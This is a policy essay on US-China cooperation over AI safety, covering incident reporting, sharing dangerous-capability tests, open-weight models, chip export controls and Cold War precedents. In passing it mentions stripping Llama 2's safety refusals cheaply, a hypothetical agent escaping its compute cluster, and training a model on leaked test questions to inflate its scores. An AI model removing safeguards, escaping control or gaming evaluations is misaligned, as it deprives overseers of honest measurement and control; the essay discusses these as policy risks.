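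Bucknall and colleagues think a common definition of an incident would let each country run its own reporting system and still compare results with the other. This would be useful even if the two governments exchanged few reports. It would also supply the public definition that the official incident channel lacks.

### A set of biological-weapons tests

Suppose American and Chinese laboratories want to test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. A full test contains questions about the difficult steps, the correct answers, a scoring method, and techniques for getting the best answer out of a model. Sharing all of it would be far riskier than sharing an incident form.

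Sharing a test for dangerous capabilities might not advance AI in general very much, but it would give a developer who wanted a dangerous model a score to aim for. The techniques for drawing out a model's best answers could also help a rival with ordinary tasks. The most serious risk is that the test could reveal other secrets. A good list of questions shows which steps defenders think are hardest for an amateur, and specialists may have learned this from classified work. The answers could also reach terrorists, whom both governments want to stop.

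Sharing a test can also make its results misleading. Suppose a model normally refuses 40% of requests like those in a 200-question test. If its developer has seen 150 of the questions and trained the model to refuse them, it will refuse about 170 of the 200, or 85%, even though it is no safer in practice.

Laboratories can avoid much of this by sharing only parts of the test. They could safely agree on what help a model should never give and on the score at which a developer must add safeguards. They could also share questions about harmless but related biology. In 2024, Nathaniel Li and colleagues published 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security after removing the most sensitive material. Such questions measure the background knowledge an attacker would need, so a high score is a warning sign but not proof that a model could help make a weapon.

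The real questions could stay secret even during a joint test. An American laboratory would load its encrypted questions onto a sealed computer, a Chinese developer would load its encrypted model, and the computer would release only the score. Bucknall and colleagues say early trials suggest this can work. Both sides would still have to trust the computer, a difficulty inspectors also face when verifying a training run.

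### What open models and published papers change

Much of this caution is pointless if the rival can already download the information. Let q be the probability that a rival would soon get a piece of knowledge anyway. Sharing it then makes a difference only in the remaining cases, so the condition becomes

(1 − q) × Δp × H > (1 − q) × c.

The (1 − q) cancels out because it multiplies both the gain and the loss. As long as q is below 1, a high likelihood that the knowledge will spread makes both smaller but doesn't turn a bad bargain into a good one.

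Talks can, however, reduce the risk of an accident without revealing anything new if they persuade a developer to use a safety method it already knows about but has neglected, perhaps because the method costs money and customers don't ask for it. Methods that anyone can read about but few companies use are therefore among the best subjects for safety talks. American scientists can also usually discuss them without an export licence.

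Chinese companies appear to underuse safety tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31, or 3.6%, had a published model-specific safety result, and only nine had one by the time of release, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests in private, but outside testers also found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests about biological weapons less reliably than American models did, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*.

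Outsiders could run that test because Moonshot had published the model's weights. American scientists don't need China's permission to look for dangerous abilities in an open-weight model, and the Chinese developer has no secret left to protect in the finished model. The scientists still can't see its training data, the tests its developer ran or the models the developer has not released.

Open weights also make some safety methods less useful. In 2023 researchers removed the refusals from a version of Llama 2, an open model from the American company Meta, for less than $200. Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* treats the spread of Chinese open models as a sign of how little developers' safeguards can do. Teaching a developer to train better refusals will not stop a determined attacker if anyone can remove them.

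A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did about as well as before on ordinary tasks and resisted later training on the missing material, although they could still use it if someone included it in a question. This method is nearly ideal to share with a rival because it is public, does not make a model more capable, and suits the open models that Chinese companies release.

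These models have also given the United States more to lose from poor Chinese safety. Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Kimi K3 and other Chinese models were gaining American users (*China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). An American company that builds on one of them inherits its weaknesses, which increases H. Hass and Chan discuss another danger in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, "safety arbitrage", in which criminals choose whichever country's model has the weakest rules. Chan, the Brookings researcher, proposes shared but non-binding limits on help with cyber, chemical and biological attacks.

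Rivals can also learn from closed American models. In distillation, a developer puts a huge number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. On 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai of doing this to American models on an industrial scale. China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded, while its commerce ministry defended distillation as normal industry practice. If the agencies are right, Chinese developers have already obtained some of what American laboratories learned through RLHF, without anyone explaining the method. They may have copied the models' capabilities more fully than their safety behaviour, since a developer chooses the questions and has little reason to ask ones the stronger model will refuse.

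### Chinese fears about safety questions

Chinese officials have their own reasons to be careful. According to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, Beijing worries that Americans use safety as an excuse to preserve their lead. When American AI executives called for slower development in September 2026, Chinese state media described the idea as a "Cold War playbook" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*).

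Some American arguments for the talks would confirm these suspicions. Chow reported that Jeannette Chu, who once handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing, defended dialogue partly as a way to understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. American officials have similar suspicions and allege that China sends spies to unofficial talks.

A safety test result shows what a model can do, and a list of its failures shows how to attack it. IAPS counts "unintended capabilities disclosure" among the possible harms of unofficial talks, a risk both countries face.

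The chip controls make reporting an accident risky in a way that only the Chinese side faces. Suppose a Chinese company reports that an agent escaped from a cluster of B200s in Malaysia. American officials might learn something useful about the accident, but they would also learn where the company was renting advanced chips, and BIS could use the report to cut off its supply. The company would be wise to leave out the hardware or not report at all. The controls can therefore discourage honest safety reporting, even when the accident has nothing to do with trade.

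*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, recommends that rivals tell each other where their main data centres are and how capable their unreleased systems have become. This would help each government judge whether the other was close to building something catastrophic, and would prepare the way for verification. The argument is strong if both governments are seriously considering limits. Until they are, China would be giving the locations of its chips to the country trying to restrict its access to them, so it seems unlikely to agree.

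Chinese experts are open to some exchanges on AI safety. Another Tsinghua CISS commentary supports joint discussions of evaluation and safety testing, and better communication about major incidents. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published its own tests of 18 models in seven areas of risk, and found biological and chemical dangers in most of the models. Chinese institutions are evidently willing to discuss such results when they choose what to publish.

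An exchange of methods would fit this preference better than a request for data. Each country could test its own models with procedures both had agreed on, then publish as much as it wished. American and Russian engineers did something similar when each side built its own system for monitoring warheads. But they also tested each other's systems. Without a comparable check, neither government could tell whether the other had run its AI tests honestly.

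## What happens to talks when controls tighten

Both governments would have to keep meeting to check each other's AI tests, and either could walk out if the other tightened its export controls. American and Soviet scientific cooperation shrank in the early 1980s, when trade controls also tightened. It recovered a few years later, although the controls were still about as strict.

### American–Soviet cooperation by period

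During President Nixon's visit to Moscow in May 1972, the US and Soviet governments agreed to work together on science and technology, space, medicine and the environment, in the same week that they signed the ABM Treaty. The 11 science agreements of 1972–74 covered subjects from ocean research to artificial hearts. They ran for fixed terms, usually five years, so either government could end one by letting it expire.

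In January 1980 the Soviet authorities exiled the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had criticised the invasion of Afghanistan, to the closed city of Gorky. The next month the US National Academy of Sciences suspended its joint seminars with the Soviet Academy for six months, and later extended the suspension. This was a protest against the treatment of a colleague and had nothing to do with technology leaks. The US Academy let individual scientists decide whether to take part in exchange visits, and from 1981 its new arms control committee met Soviet counterparts.

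Poland's communist rulers imposed martial law on 13 December 1981, and on 29 December President Reagan announced sanctions against the Soviet Union for its part in the crackdown. He stopped new export licences for computers and other advanced technology. In the same statement he refused to renew the US-Soviet agreements on energy and on science and technology. Both lapsed in 1982, as did the one on space. Reagan also ended the transport agreement in 1983, after the Soviet attack on a Korean airliner. The agreements on medicine, the environment and several other subjects survived, mostly with less activity.

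Reagan proposed reviving the dormant agreements in June 1984. He and Gorbachev approved new exchanges in Geneva in November 1985, and the two academies signed a new agreement in 1986, while Sakharov was still in Gorky. A new space agreement followed in 1987. Meanwhile, CoCom's members agreed on tougher rules for computers in 1984 and strengthened enforcement after the Toshiba affair. Washington relaxed its controls on oil and gas equipment in January 1987, but refused CoCom exceptions for the Soviet Union until 1989.

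| Period | Export controls | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 1949–53 | Tightening fast | Almost none |
| 1954–68 | Shorter list, still broad | Pugwash; academy exchanges from 1959; the hotline |
| 1969–79 | Looser | Eleven science agreements; ABM Treaty; Incidents at Sea Agreement |
| 1980–84 | Strict | Four agreements lapse; hotline and naval reviews continue |
| 1985–88 | Strict | Science agreements revive; nuclear test experiments; Risk Reduction Centers |

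The last two periods are the most informative because controls were about equally strict in both, but cooperation fell in the first and rose in the second. The main change was political, as Gorbachev wanted better relations and Reagan was ready to respond.

Controls still affected what the revived cooperation covered. Pentagon officials worried that a joint design for a fusion reactor would give away technology. In January 1989, the two governments replaced the lapsed science agreement with one limited to basic research. Washington put the same limit on its science agreement with China in December 2024.

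### When one crisis causes both

Reagan tightened the controls and dropped the science agreements on the same day because of events in Poland. Crises like this make strict controls and broken talks occur together even if neither affects the other.

In a hypothetical 100 years of relations between two rivals, 20 years have a serious crisis. In a crisis year there is an 80% chance that controls tighten and, separately, a 70% chance that talks break down. In a calm year the chances are 10% and 5%.

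| | Years | Years in which talks break down | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls tighten | 24 | 11.6 | 48% |
| Controls do not tighten | 76 | 6.4 | 8% |

In the example, talks break down almost six times as often in years when controls tighten, even though controls have no effect on talks. The pattern disappears when only crisis years are compared, because talks in those years break down 70% of the time whether or not controls tighten.

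The more useful cases are those in which controls tightened without a new political crisis. In the summer of 1987, the US Senate voted to punish Toshiba, and Western governments promised stricter enforcement. That September, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.

The comparison with China is imperfect because Soviet leaders were used to strict controls, having lived with CoCom since 1949, while Chinese leaders have faced a new American restriction every few months. If sudden changes provoke governments more than steady strictness does, the Soviet record makes it look easier than it is for talks and controls to coexist.

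### Official AI talks, May 2024 to October 2026

The first official US-China AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. McGuire, who ran AI policy towards China at the National Security Council at the time, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China's diplomats complained there about the chip controls. The Chinese foreign ministry's public summary also recorded an objection to American restrictions.

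China's complaint about the controls does not establish that it tied AI safety to chips, although some people take it as evidence that it did. McGuire does not say that China made progress on safety conditional on the controls. In November 2024 China joined the statement on nuclear decisions without getting any relief from the controls, and Washington extended them about two weeks later. However, the two governments never held a second round of the Geneva talks, and quietly refusing to meet can work like an unspoken condition.

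Official talks restarted after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices, while Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed only an "intergovernmental dialogue", according to MacCarthy and Schonander.

Accusations of theft then took up much of the summer. After the release of Kimi K3, American officials and companies argued over whether Chinese developers had copied American models by distillation, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards. Xiao adds that a Chinese vulnerability database reported a "backdoor" in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. The FBI and other agencies made the formal accusation on 8 September.

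Twelve days later Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. The same round of talks covered tariff cuts and an extension of the trade truce.

Bessent and He handle AI accidents, tariffs and complaints about export restrictions, so either can easily link one issue to another. The Soviet and American navies avoided this problem because the officers who reviewed collisions had no say over computer exports. By most accounts, Bessent and He left chips out of their AI discussion in September. But looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests that week, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

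Trump seemed to want little from the talks. On the morning of the Washington summit, he posted that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way. The two governments still agreed on the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue and the incident channel by the end of the summit. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that competition made it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

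In October Washington ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products and sanctioned Chinese companies for allegedly stealing trade secrets. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), China's commerce ministry denounced both actions and threatened "all necessary measures". It also asked Washington to "make good use" of the AI dialogue.

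The October measures gave Beijing an excuse to cancel the dialogue, but Beijing asked to continue it. Chinese officials may value the safety talks enough to protect them from the dispute. McGuire would probably say they want a place to press for fewer restrictions. The ministry's statement fits both explanations because it contains both a request for dialogue and a demand that Washington lift the measures.

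China also raised its objections in the trade talks. Its vice premier expressed "serious concern" about recent American restrictions in a video call with Treasury Secretary Bessent and the US trade representative on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026). Both sides still promised to continue the consultations.

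### The week of the Shenzhen meeting

According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a New York speech on 10 November that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. He also said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Two days later, a *China Daily* editorial called it contradictory to promote AI cooperation while restricting technology exports.

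On Monday 16 November the US Commerce Department announced its rule on remote access to chips. Two Chinese ministries replied on Tuesday. The foreign ministry spokesperson called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against the two countries' common understandings, according to China.org.cn's *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but said it hoped to settle differences through consultation. Neither ministry threatened to cancel the AI talks.

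The Asia-Pacific summit opened in Shenzhen on Wednesday, with Trump in the city. Xi called for deeper AI cooperation in his speech to business leaders there.

The chip rule took effect on Thursday, the day Trump and Xi met. According to China's state news agency, Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump suggested cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. They agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. Xinhua's account does not mention the chip rule. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed exactly what super intelligence meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

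On Friday Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should be involved in any major military action that uses AI. In the same interview he said the administration had curtailed remote access to chips, AsiaOne reported.

The week produced more talk of agreement than agreed text.

| Subject | Published text | Spoken account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular AI dialogue and incident channel | Both governments, September 2026 | Bessent and others |
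| Human control of nuclear decisions | White House, November 2024 | None needed |
| Human control of AI in general | Xi's remarks in the Chinese account of Shenzhen | Xi, September 2026 |
| Humans in major military actions | None | Bessent, 20 November |
| "Minimum guardrails" | None | Trump, 19 November |
| Exchange of testing methods | None | Bessent, 10 November |

The military pledge would be the most important if it were real, because it goes well beyond nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account of the meeting mentions only human control of AI in general, so a Chinese officer could truthfully say that Beijing has published no promise to keep a person in charge of, for example, a drone attack. Bessent may have accurately described a sincere understanding, but without a written text the two militaries can easily remember it differently.

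The September texts also promised another exchange under the SI Dialogue in November. Bessent had said senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen to discuss AI risks, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal. As late as 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri wrote in the Chinese news outlet Caixin that the next dialogue was set for that month. By early December, neither government had publicly described such a session.

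Officials could say that the presidents' conversation was the promised exchange, since "exchange" is a loose word. Officials may also have met privately. If there was no separate session, the chip rule is an obvious possible cause, because it appeared three days before the presidents met. In September Xiao had asked both governments to avoid this kind of timing. But on 10 November, six days before the rule, Bessent was already presenting the presidents' meeting as the way to advance the dialogue. The plan for a separate session may have lapsed before the rule appeared, or may never have been firm.

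Washington kept adding restrictions after the meeting. On 24 November Caixin reported that Washington had blacklisted Megaspeed and other South-East Asian companies, one of them linked to Alibaba.

### Taiwan and chips

China has often broken off talks with the United States, but usually because of Taiwan.

| Date | American action | What happened to talks |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan | China cancels three sets of military talks and suspends cooperation in five other areas, including climate and drugs |
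| October 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips | Climate talks resume the next month |
| October 2023 | Tighter chip controls | Biden and Xi restore military contacts and endorse AI talks the next month |
| July 2024 | Arms sales to Taiwan | China suspends nuclear arms control talks after one round |
| December 2024 | Tighter chip and memory controls | China bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the next day |
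| November 2026 | Rule on remote access to chips | Trump and Xi meet three days later |

China has mostly answered trade restrictions with trade restrictions of its own. It suspends talks in disputes over Taiwan, perhaps because it has few other ways to punish an arms sale without risking a fight. In 2022, China had already suspended military talks before the October chip controls, so anyone who ignored the order of events could easily blame the controls for the suspension.

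The table probably slightly understates how much chip controls disrupt talks. When China suspended talks because of Taiwan, it announced the decision publicly, but a meeting that officials never schedule leaves no such record. The lack of a second round after Geneva may be an example. The Shenzhen summit is also weak evidence of whether China would protect an ordinary session between experts, because China was the host and would have lost a great deal by turning Trump away over a chip rule.

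A crisis over Taiwan may therefore threaten the AI dialogue more than another chip rule would. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump to "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan to avoid major setbacks in relations. Placing the dialogue inside the trade consultations could give it some protection, because China left economic talks off its list of suspensions in 2022, but it also exposes the dialogue to disputes over chips.

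### Whether pressure makes China bargain

McGuire argues that the United States should tighten controls in order to get a real safety agreement later. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. China is about eight months behind in AI and believes it can catch up.
2. While it believes this, it will reject any limit that slows it down, and will probably break any limit it accepts.
3. Tighter controls could widen the American lead to between 18 and 24 months.
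4. Chinese leaders would then fear American AI enough to want limits on both countries. They would also fear that superior American models would catch them cheating.

McGuire has a good case that tighter controls would hurt China. He expects Chinese companies to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. The analysis that put China at one-seventh of America's level measured total computing power rather than what each country's companies produce, and the gap between the figures suggests that China still depends heavily on foreign chips.

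It is much less clear that a larger lead would make China agree to limits. McGuire's main precedent is the hotline and the partial nuclear test ban that Washington and Moscow signed in 1963, which he credits to the shock of the Cuban missile crisis. The United States was far ahead in long-range missiles at the time, but neither agreement limited them. Moscow accepted limits on these missiles in 1972, after it had caught up. This suggests that a country may be more willing to freeze a competition once it is no longer losing.

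China can also retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting rare earth exports. McGuire says China would have little leverage in negotiations if it were far behind in AI, but its leverage from rare earths doesn't depend on how good its AI models are.

Controls can also weaken the leverage they provide over time. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips. He thinks they are many years behind. If he is right, American leverage could last long enough to be useful, but each year of controls gives Chinese customers another reason to support domestic suppliers.

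Nobody has really tested McGuire's theory. China accepted the SI Dialogue without the larger lead he wants, but the dialogue imposes no limits. The theory would gain support only if the lead grew substantially and China then accepted a burdensome limit it had previously refused.

### Keeping the controls off the table

MacCarthy and Schonander adopt the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each country describes how it tests models and reduces risks, then does whatever it thinks sensible without waiting for the other. The countries make no bargain, so a dispute over chips can't break one. MacCarthy and Schonander also want controls kept out of the talks, as does McGuire, so supporters and critics of maximum pressure agree on that point.

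Meetings have continued through several rounds of controls since 2022, which gives some support to the view that safety talks can be kept separate from disputes over technology. The Cold War hotline and naval reviews also survived much worse quarrels. But the separation works only if China cooperates, and its diplomats brought up chips in Geneva anyway. An American chair can decline to negotiate on chips but can't stop the Chinese delegation from spending meeting time on them.

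Separation also limits what the talks can achieve. A government will share a test method or a phone number without asking for anything in return, but it will probably want a concession before it delays a profitable model or lets inspectors into a data centre.

### Trading controls for safety commitments

More writers have warned against trading looser controls for safety commitments than have defended the idea. McGuire lists looser controls as an option but rejects it. MacCarthy and Schonander oppose offering China better chips in return for limits on its open models. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, argues that governments should not barter chip access for promises about cross-border dangers.

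The best argument for trading chip access for safety cooperation is that it would offer Beijing something it wants. The two governments have already traded controls for other things, as when Washington allowed H20 sales in 2025 alongside a deal on rare-earth magnets. If chips can be exchanged for magnets, they might also be exchanged for independent tests of dangerous models.

One reason is that the two halves of the bargain are hard to match. Suppose the United States sells China 100,000 H200s in return for a five-year promise to test models before release. If China stops testing after a year, the chips will keep working and Washington can't take them back. Delivering 5,000 chips every three months would reduce the risk. If China broke its promise after a year and inspectors needed six months to notice, China would have about 30,000 chips instead of 100,000.

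Rented computing power would suit such a deal better, because the operator of a data centre in a third country can cut off a customer within minutes. The November rule restricts this kind of access, but officials review licences case by case, so a future administration could still approve some access as part of a deal.

Trading chips for safety measures could also reward bad behaviour, by giving a government a reason to withhold precautions it would otherwise take for its own benefit. Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, so the United States might have to offer a lot to get a deal. More advanced chips would tempt them more but would also take away more of the United States' lead.

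American attempts to use trade with the Soviet Union in this way had poor results. Congress passed the Jackson–Vanik amendment at the end of 1974, which made normal tariffs conditional on freer emigration. Moscow rejected the 1972 trade agreement within weeks. About 35,000 Jews left the Soviet Union in 1973, but only about 13,000 in 1975. The number rose to about 51,000 in 1979 while the amendment was still in force, so emigration probably depended more on general relations than on the tariff offer. Soviet leaders had quietly allowed emigration before, but they objected to a public condition on how they treated their citizens. A bargain over model tests would be less humiliating, especially if American laboratories accepted the same tests.

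### Safety talk as containment

Beijing suspects that Washington uses AI safety to hold China back. Thorbecke cites a warning to this effect from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster. In a July speech, Xi called for human control of AI and opposed "overstretching the national security concept". Other governments share the concern. Pakistan's foreign minister told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", according to Roytburg.

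Beijing has some reason to suspect that American safety proposals are meant to restrain China. McGuire openly presents tighter controls as the route to AI safety, and American officials often describe Chinese models as the danger. A ban on releasing powerful open-weight models would mostly affect Chinese companies. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see American pressure on open models as an indirect way to restrain China, and they point out that Washington encourages open models at home.

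The United States introduced the main chip controls in 2022 for military reasons, without needing AI safety as an excuse. Its proposals since September 2026, an incident channel and an exchange of testing methods, would not reduce China's computing power. Beijing benefits from describing safety demands as containment, because this gives it an easy answer to criticism of its own companies. According to figures from Concordia AI that Thorbecke cites, only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety results alongside any release in the past year. Yet the number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety published each month grew by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, so Chinese scientists evidently don't regard the subject as an American trick.

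One way to judge an American proposal is to ask whether it would bind American laboratories as tightly as Chinese ones. Abiri suggests that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Such a rule could pass the test if it covered closed and open models alike, but it would require Trump to accept guardrails at home. An easier gesture would be to grant Xiao's request and publish the next chip rule a week after a meeting instead of three days before it, which would give chip buyers a few more days to place orders.
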